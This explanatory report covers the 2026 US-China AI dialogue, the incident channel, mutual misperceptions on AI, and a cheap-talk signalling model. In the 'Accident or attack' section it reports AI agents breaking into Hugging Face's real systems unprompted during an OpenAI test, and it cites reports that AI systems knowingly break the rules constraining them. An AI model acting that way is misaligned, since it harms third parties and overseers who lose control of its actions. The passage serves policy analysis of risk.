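# US-China issue-management dialogue on AI and technology

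## What issue-management dialogue is and what Washington and Beijing have held so far

Issue-management dialogue is regular official talk between two governments about specific shared problems. It aims only to reduce accidents and misreadings while the two states remain rivals. An older example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They do not try to settle who owns the South China Sea.

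In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), agreed to hold an issue-management dialogue on AI and to open a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Their governments had previously held only two known sessions on the subject, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York a few days before the announcement. The agreement does not limit what either country may build. Observers disagree about whether such talks correct wrong beliefs or only give each government a meeting to point to, and whether they can continue when the rest of the relationship breaks down.

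### Negotiation, crisis calls and strategic dialogue

In issue-management dialogue, officials explain what their own government did, ask what the other government meant, and agree on small procedures. Neither side has to give anything in return for what the other tells it. In a negotiation, the two sides exchange concessions. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that at the same September summit the two governments carried forward a plan to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. Each side makes its cuts in return for the other's. Issue management turns into negotiation if one side practices what diplomats call linkage, by demanding something in return for attending, such as chips in return for a safety meeting.

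Crisis communication happens during an emergency, when minutes count and the people on the line may never have met. The September agreement on an incident channel is for this kind of communication. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also lists a promise by the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Officials can use the regular dialogue to work out beforehand what an alert would mean, because without that preparation the two people on a hotline may not agree on what has gone wrong.

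Broad strategic dialogue covers the whole relationship. In 2026 it produced the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which appears in the White House fact sheet on the May summit in Beijing, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the two capitals define the phrase differently. Leaders can tolerate that kind of vagueness for years, but two officials deciding whether a runaway AI agent warrants a phone call need more precise terms.

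Real meetings do not keep to these categories. The CFR analysis describes the new US-China boards for trade and investment as "a management device" and not a strategic settlement, though the boards exist largely to bargain. It also lists AI among the hard questions that the two governments left outside those boards. Yet when officials discussed AI in September, they did so during trade talks, with the same two men in charge. Even analysts who are wary of accommodation expect this sort of contact to continue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), published after the May summit by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, forecast engagement aimed at managing tensions and limiting risks without resolving the core conflicts.

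### Who sits at the table

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, who can commit their governments and so tend to stay close to their instructions. Track 2 talks involve only unofficial experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers. They can speculate and concede points without their governments having to disown what they say, but they cannot make commitments on their governments' behalf. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, so that serving officials can hear ideas they could not propose themselves.

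Issue-management dialogue in the strict sense is Track 1. The other tracks supply it with ideas and some early indication of what the other side will accept. Beijing hosted a third China-US Track 1.5 dialogue in August 2026, according to a Beijing Review headline. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed leading participants in Track 2 talks, along with a California state senator and a former OpenAI engineer. It concluded from the interviews that the prospects for cooperation had improved over a few months. Its article, which 华尔街见闻 republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), is informed commentary, not a government position.

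### What each side says the talks are for

American officials mostly speak of risk and competition. In its chronology for early 2024, ICAS, a Washington research institute, records that the Biden administration said it wanted to "maintain open lines of communication and responsibly manage competition". Under President Donald Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken the lead. In a May 2026 interview, Bessent described a protocol of best practices with a narrow purpose aimed at third parties, which was to ensure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* includes a transcript of the interview.

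By November, Bessent had widened the dialogue's aims. In a speech in New York on the 10th, he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to his prepared remarks as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Systems" presumably means the two states, not their software. Preventing misunderstanding is close to a definition of issue management, because it requires neither government to give anything up.

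Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post after the September summit that Washington is committed to dialogue. But he added that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Chinese officials broadly want the dialogue to move toward shared rules. Foreign minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should guard against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing has long argued that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. Geopolitechs infers a second motive from the Geneva talks, where Chinese diplomats appeared to treat AI much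 as they had treated climate, as a technical subject that is also a pillar of cooperation and helps steady the whole relationship.

Officials on both sides want to exchange views on risks, and both sides say that humans should stay in control of the technology. They can hold several useful meetings before their different goals for the talks matter. A Chinese delegate who hopes for common rules will see comparing test methods as a beginning, while an American delegate under Kratsios's instruction may see it as the full purpose of the talks.

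### Woodside and Geneva, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on the risks of advanced AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese team had come chiefly to manage the relationship, while the US team had come chiefly to discuss AI, and this difference probably helped limit what the talks achieved.

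The talks produced no joint statement, project or agreed rule, and each government published its own summary. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and protested against US restrictions, including export controls on AI chips. Both said they wanted to continue.

They did not do so for more than two years. Biden and Xi returned to the subject in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that was an understanding between leaders, not a session of the dialogue. Geopolitechs reports that after Trump took office in January 2025, his administration was lukewarm about reviving the AI safety talks, and that in practice the two governments argued about chips and computing power.

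### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and discussed AI. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not announced this by then, although Bessent had said on television that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". Specialists consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, were cautious about the new channels for consultation.

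In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that they would be the first talks on AI under the Trump administration.

The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Bessent led the American one, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese state report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was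 the first only under that mechanism, because the two sides had already held AI talks in Geneva. On the Chinese side, the subject had now moved from the diplomats to the officials who handle tariffs.

Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) compares this proposal with Trump's public statements. On the morning of 24 September, before his meeting with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Chinese officials trying to understand American policy that week had different accounts from the president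 and his Treasury secretary.

### The two texts of September

The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the AI passages of both. The passages run in parallel for three sentences and differ as follows.

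| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "The two countries established" | "The two sides agree[d] on the establishment of" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
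| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI as a whole. In the technical literature, the term refers only to machines far beyond human ability, but the dialogue is not limited to these. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments therefore used different names for the subject of the dialogue on the day they announced it, though the difference has no practical effect for now.

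The difference over dates is more substantive. On a strict reading, an October meeting would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), translated the American phrase as "before November". The verbs also differ, so that the dialogue already exists in the American version, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. Both texts still refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count an earlier one, most likely the New York session.

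Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained what would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on detail and said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level mechanisms as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

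### The exchange due in November

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US-China AI dialogue first meet?"). Her answer is consistent with the fact that the foreign ministry is no longer in charge of the subject.

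Yuyuan Tantian heard from people close to the Chinese negotiators that time had been very short in September and that both sides had left the specifics for November. It listed three likely topics:

- a common way to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- the scope, timing and content of incident notices, and the consequences if a government fails to send one;
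- a wider setting for the discussion, in which China takes full part and more countries have a voice.

Bessent set out the American list in a speech on 10 November. He expected officials to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, and he confirmed the agreement on a direct channel for serious incidents. Both lists include incident alerts, but the Chinese list leaves out testing before release and adds a voice for other countries. Bessent also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, because their interests would sometimes diverge.

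Trump and Xi were supposed to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The day before the summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as pending and noted that no public statement identified who would staff the channel. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was describing a conversation between the presidents, not a working session of the dialogue.

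It is unclear whether that session took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), a 24 November article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri for the Chinese news group Caixin (财新网), still referred to the next exchange only as set for November. As of 5 December, there is no known public record of a November session, including a date, a list of participants or a summary from either government. Officials may have met privately or not met at all that month. The two governments may instead count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had presented it as part of the dialogue.

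In any of these cases, the dialogue does not yet meet the definition's requirement that it be regular. The public record shows two government sessions on AI, held 28 months apart, and the second also covered tariffs. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

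## How the two sides misread each other on AI

Bessent said in November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding, but he did not say what the two governments had misunderstood. A misperception is a wrong belief about the other side's capabilities, intentions or reasons for acting. On AI, Americans and Chinese hold such beliefs, or could easily form them, about at least five things: why the other side is in talks, what it is trying to build, how careful it is, what it means by its words, and whether anyone ordered its machines' actions.

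### The security dilemma

The usual starting point is the work of Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, on the security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* takes its definition from his best-known article, where he observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". The dilemma can pull states that want only to be safe into competition, and even into war.

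In the spring of 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, exposed major software vulnerabilities. Banks hurried to repair their networks, and Bessent's Treasury worked with the eleven largest to make sure they did, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Americans could reasonably call that defense, but an official in Beijing could just as reasonably notice that an American company now had a tool for finding vulnerabilities and that patching American banks did nothing to protect Chinese ones.

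Suppose Beijing then builds a similar tool. American officials know their own intentions were defensive, so they may see no innocent reason for Beijing's response, and they respond in turn. Jervis called this the spiral model. A spiral can start even when both governments act sensibly, because each is guarding against what it cannot know about the other, but mistaken beliefs make it escalate faster.

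Jervis argued that the security dilemma weakens when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart, because a data center looks the same from outside whatever its models are for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI also can't be counted the way planes or missiles can. Analysts disagree about whether AI favors the attacker. Some of those cited in the paper fear that it could strip a country of its nuclear deterrent, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent that.

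Jervis also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, though both would be better off if neither did. States in this position are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm and when each expects the other to cooperate. A false expectation can therefore spoil an arrangement that both sides want.

### Why the other side came to the table

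On 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. According to Lawder, Bessent did not think such discussions would happen if China were ahead.

Chinese state media and commentators later said the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it worried that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). A Global Times commentary described the progress of Chinese open-source models and concluded, "The United States' panic makes sense." Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, saw the request as a maneuver before the American midterm elections and an attempt to write global rules that would permanently hold other countries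 back.

These statements do not carry equal weight, because Bessent leads the American delegation, while the Chinese remarks come from a Party newspaper and commentators whose views Chinese negotiators may not share. Beijing's official account was blander. In late September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

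Each government can easily misread the other because it can see that its rival has agreed to meet but not why. The rival may be weak, confident, really worried about the technology or looking for good headlines. People tend to pick the explanation that flatters their own side, and the evidence on who is ahead in AI does little to rule it out because the answer depends on the measure. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's best models trailed the American ones by several months or more. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) cites that year's Stanford AI report for the view that the performance gap had effectively closed. The American public is more pessimistic than either, with 36 percent saying China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent saying the United States was, in a Pew survey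 that Seth and Quaggin covered for the South China Morning Post in July. The survey measured public opinion, not officials' beliefs, though officials have to answer to the public.

Misjudging the other side's motives affects how each side interprets a proposal. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy article notes that safety talks look like a delaying tactic to whichever party believes it is behind. An American who thinks Beijing came to the talks out of weakness will probably wait for concessions, and a Chinese official who thinks Washington came out of fear has much the same reason to wait. Each will then mistake the other's patience for stubbornness.

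### What the other side is trying to build

Much American argument about AI assumes that the US and China are racing toward the same goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI, a level below superintelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives spread the idea of a race. For example, in an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a private interest exaggerated foreign threats.

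The two sides also misread each other because people judge a rival by the standards they apply to themselves. An essay in American Affairs, for example, criticizes Americans for measuring the contest by benchmarks, data centers and AGI timelines, which are their own preferred categories.

Chan gave the House committee a different account. He thinks Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming at AGI. The spending partly fits his account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chinese firms also have less capital and fewer chips, so their lower spending does not prove that they are less ambitious. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that his country's advantage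 "was never about building the largest model" and lay in its many factories and uses for AI, according to Asia Times. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, people who knew China's research community reported widespread doubt there that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed. The study describes its international comparisons as speculative because it had little data for them.

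The United States has not always acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues observe that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race.

Yet the case that China is uninterested in AGI has weakened. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was almost certain and that superintelligence would follow. ChinaTalk (2025) described this as a first for a major Chinese technology firm. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring pathways toward AGI and lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the Chinese lab Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very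 plain idea".

Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese scientists use the term AGI for a machine that learns by acting in the physical world, with cameras and robot bodies, so they expect it to take longer than American labs do. The American labs mostly expect AI that writes code to build its own successors. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet converted. Chinese companies also do things that an American lab would count as steps toward self-improvement, but they don't use that term. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. Analysts who search Chinese speeches for American terms will therefore miss relevant activity, and they may read too much into a plan that mentions AGI.

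The belief that both states are running the same race was mostly wrong about Chinese government policy in the spring of 2026. It was less wrong about the leading Chinese firms, and it may become more accurate. The rival account also has a weakness, because it often credits China with being ahead in using AI, while CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys of adoption contradict one another. In a July 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organizations were using generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, but other surveys and criteria give different results.

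What Chinese defense writers think of their own position is better documented, because several researchers have sat down and read them:

- CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from a research center at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or surpass the United States militarily, and many worried that China's forces were still behind.
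- Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, analyzed 140 Chinese academic articles and found considerable admiration for American leadership, with more interest in catching up than in overtaking.
- RAND (2026) covered more than 100 articles from 16 military journals between January 2024 and July 2025. It concluded that China's military treats AI as central to its goal of matching or surpassing American forces by mid-century.

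Published articles are imperfect evidence, since an officer who wants a bigger budget has reason to write that the other side is ahead. Still, they suggest how a Chinese engineer could think his program is catching up while an American analyst sees the same program as an attempt to overtake.

### Whether the other side has dropped its safeguards

Safeguards are hard to see from abroad. Satellites will not show that a lab spent two months testing a model or decided not to release it. For a military planner who knows nothing about a rival's precautions, the cautious assumption is that there are none. Every month of testing at home then looks like a month's advantage for the rival. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from three American writers on AI strategy that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

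Sam Bresnick, who wrote the CSET study, kept hearing in Washington that China cares less about AI risk than Americans do. He told Lawfare that he asked people in government and industry why they believed this, but their answers never quite satisfied him, so he spent about six months reading what Chinese defense experts had written.

The civilian record does not support the blanket belief that China is unconcerned about extreme AI risks. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by senior figures in both countries. They found a paper in which Peking University computer scientists called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that many American researchers also fear. A Chinese national standard told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves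 or modify themselves. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection can show that the worry exists in China but not how common it is.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, in April 2024. About 85 percent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. But only 17 percent thought AI could one day threaten the human race, while 64 percent disagreed. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question, about 60 percent supported a pause.

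The American assumption is partly right about extinction but badly wrong about regulation. Even this conclusion needs some caution, because the students had to give their WeChat account names to be paid, and regulation and cooperation with Washington were the two questions on which the Chinese government's own preference was clear. The students also answered before AI could do most of what it can do now.

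Beijing debates its rules behind closed doors, so foreign scholars have to work out its intentions from public messages and successive revisions. Chinese observers have the opposite problem of too much evidence, because American politicians argue in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a consensus in both parties that no rule should slow the country down in its competition with China, and the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that Washington has become less keen on regulation, but would be wrong to conclude that American labs have stopped testing their models. Bessent's own list for the dialogue includes methods for testing models before release.

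Calls for caution on AI do not necessarily help the two sides understand each other. When Americans argued in September about whether to slow AI down, Chinese experts said that both camps shared an underlying aim of containing China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of AI whose goals could diverge from human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. An American who already doubted Chinese sincerity could easily dismiss the warning.

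### What the words mean

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety," which in English usually means protection from accidents, and "security," which usually means protection from enemies. A translator into English has to choose one, and the choice changes what the reader thinks the document is about.

The Chinese word *anquan* can be correctly translated as either "safety" or "security". Wasil and Durgin use "security" for the Chinese standard that warns about self-copying models, translating its title as "Security Requirements". Besides its passage on deception and self-replication, the standard lists content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system among the main risks. Western AI researchers would class the first concern as safety and the second as censorship, but in Chinese both are *anquan*. Corvino and Li use "safety" for the same word in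 a Communist Party decision of July 2024, which they translate as calling for "AI safety oversight systems".

The stock phrase "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) can mean either that a model will not harm its users or that it will not harm the state. If Chinese delegates propose common standards for secure and controllable AI, the Americans may take this as a request to endorse political censorship and refuse. The Americans could then honestly report that they had refused to endorse censorship, and the Chinese could just as honestly report that the Americans had turned down safety standards.

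Other terms shift in meaning as well. Qian writes that in 2017 one could safely read *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) in a government text as general-purpose AI, but in the 2026 plan it seems to mean AGI. The *Qiushi* article used 智能爆发, which translates as "intelligence explosion", though jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The difference matters for judging whether the Party has started to worry about runaway AI.

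Even the idea of trust causes misunderstanding. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, explains in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western security officials tend to think rules and openness gradually produce trust, while Chinese diplomats more often want trust before they cooperate. An American who proposes exchanging test results to build confidence may sound presumptuous to a Chinese counterpart, who in turn may sound evasive when he asks for better relations first.

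### Accident or attack

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI, the independent evaluator METR and the UK AI Security Institute on that summer's incidents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

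The agents entered Hugging Face, a private company, and OpenAI and METR published accounts of what had happened. If the agents had entered a Chinese state bank instead, investigators in Beijing would have traced the intrusion to an American company. They might have recalled that Bessent, in his May interview, called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners" of the government. Washington would have denied ordering the intrusion whether or not it had done so, so its denial would not have settled the question. An American investigator who found a Chinese lab's agents inside a power company would have the same difficulty, and would probably have a stronger suspicion that the state was behind them.

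Long before AI agents, Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival's conduct as more planned and centrally directed than it is, because they see the confusion inside their own offices but only the results of the confusion in their rival's. AI agents add to the confusion by doing things that no office decided on. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that when trust is low, people may mistake a failure for an intentional act, and that the speed of AI systems gives officials less time to find out which it was.

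Neither government is publicly known to have mistaken an AI failure for an attack, so this danger is inferred from break-ins that did happen. Officials may act within hours on a wrong belief about who ordered an intrusion, whereas they can be wrong about Chinese AGI policy for years without much harm.

### Where the conflict is real

The account above could be correct and still explain little, because Jervis's spiral describes states whose goals are fundamentally compatible. If the United States and China have incompatible goals, each is right to feel threatened, and better information would only confirm the threat.

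RAND found that China's military wants to match or surpass America's, and the United States wants to prevent that. Researchers at Fudan University read the debate in Washington as an effort to keep American dominance and stop China catching up. That reading may be ungenerous, but Bessent said publicly that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. Chinese complaints that export controls are meant to contain China also start from this American aim. Spreading AI through the economy creates competition between the two countries too. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges his country to use cheap, open models to win commercial and political influence in third countries, where American companies want to sell their own models.

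Accusing the other side of misperception can also be a way to argue that only that side has to change. In 2023 Chinese officials blamed the decline in relations on a "strategic misperception" by Washington, which they said wrongly believed that China wanted to replace the United States. The Diplomat's *The Benefits (and Limits) of China-US High-Level Diplomatic Engagement* contrasts this with the American view that China's military and technological development was itself the challenge.

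Realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly by power and fear, disagree about whether a state can ever be sure of another's motives. Offensive realists think it cannot. Defensive realists think a government can reveal its motives by changing its military posture, but *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* adds that a convincing change often leaves that government more exposed to attack.

The objection is strongest on goals. Even if every American official understood that Beijing cares more about factories than about AGI, the two countries would still compete for markets and military advantage. The objection also partly applies to motives for talking, because Chinese commentators are right that Washington wants to stay ahead. It has some force on safeguards, since rivalry gives both sides a reason to cut corners, though neither gains from overestimating how much the other does so.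 It does not apply to the confusion over *anquan* or the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, because even two governments with nothing in common would want to avoid a crisis over a mistranslated word or a break-in that nobody ordered.

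## What talking can correct and what it cannot

A government's denial that it ordered a break-in proves little, because a guilty government would deny it too. Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* treats this problem as one of the few reasons rational states fight when a bargain would suit both better. Each state knows things about its own capabilities and resolve that its rival does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. AI talks have the same weakness, because a government will say it tests its models carefully whether or not it does.

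Officials can sometimes learn from what a rival tells them, even when the rival has a reason to mislead them. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn in this situation, and it depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are.

### How a biased speaker can still inform

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models it with a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the simplest version. The sender knows a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver chooses an action a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − θ)², so the best action for the receiver is θ. The sender's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so the sender prefers a slightly higher action, θ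 + b. The amount b is the sender's bias.

As an illustration, let θ be how well Chinese labs guard against some danger, and let a be how much confidence American officials place in those safeguards. The Americans want their confidence to match the facts, while Chinese officials would like it somewhat higher. (The example works just as well with the countries swapped.)

The Chinese officials cannot convey the exact value of θ. If the Americans believed every number they heard, the Chinese would inflate the numbers, the Americans would learn to discount them, and the numbers would no longer be informative. The Chinese can still convey a rough range. Suppose b is 0.1 and the Chinese use only two words, "weak" for safeguards below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above. The Americans respond to each word with the average of its range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". Officials whose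 safeguards stand at 0.2 would like the Americans to settle on 0.3. They truthfully say "weak" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

The boundary has to fall where the sender is indifferent between the two words. Working this through for any number of messages, each range turns out to be longer than the one below it by 4b. Since the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is therefore

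−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

The last column below shows how much the messages reduce the receiver's average squared error, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias b | Formula before rounding | Distinct messages | Boundaries between them | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.70 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 | none | 0% |

When there is only one message, the sender says the same thing whatever the facts are, so the receiver learns nothing. This already happens when the sender wants to shift the receiver's view by a quarter of the scale.

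Talk should therefore convey the most information on topics where the two sides' interests nearly coincide, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and almost none on topics such as who is ahead. Nobody has measured b for American or Chinese officials, and real talks cover more than one number, so the figures only illustrate the logic.

The ranges are also unequal. When b is 0.05, the lowest message covers 13 percent of the scale and the highest covers 53 percent. The Americans would therefore learn a good deal if the Chinese admitted that a safeguard works badly, but if the Chinese praised it, it could be almost anything from mediocre to excellent.

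Close interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. The model always has another outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says and the sender has no reason to choose words carefully. Two delegations that each arrive convinced the other is posturing could reach this outcome even on a subject where they agree.

Wolitzky also describes a case where bias does less damage. A seller wants a buyer to take one of two goods and earns the same from either. The seller's praise for both is worthless, but the seller can credibly say which is better. In the example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, an American might learn little by asking whether Beijing takes AI risk seriously, since the answer will be yes. Asking whether it worries more about AI-assisted pathogens or AI-assisted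 hacking could be more useful. Wolitzky cautions that such results may be fragile, because even a slight private preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says.

### Signals that cost something

If interests are too far apart for cheap talk to work, a government can still make itself believed by doing something costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops. In AI, a president who publicly promised to test every frontier model before release would be tying his hands, if voters or Congress cared. A government that made a company hold back a finished model would be sinking a cost.

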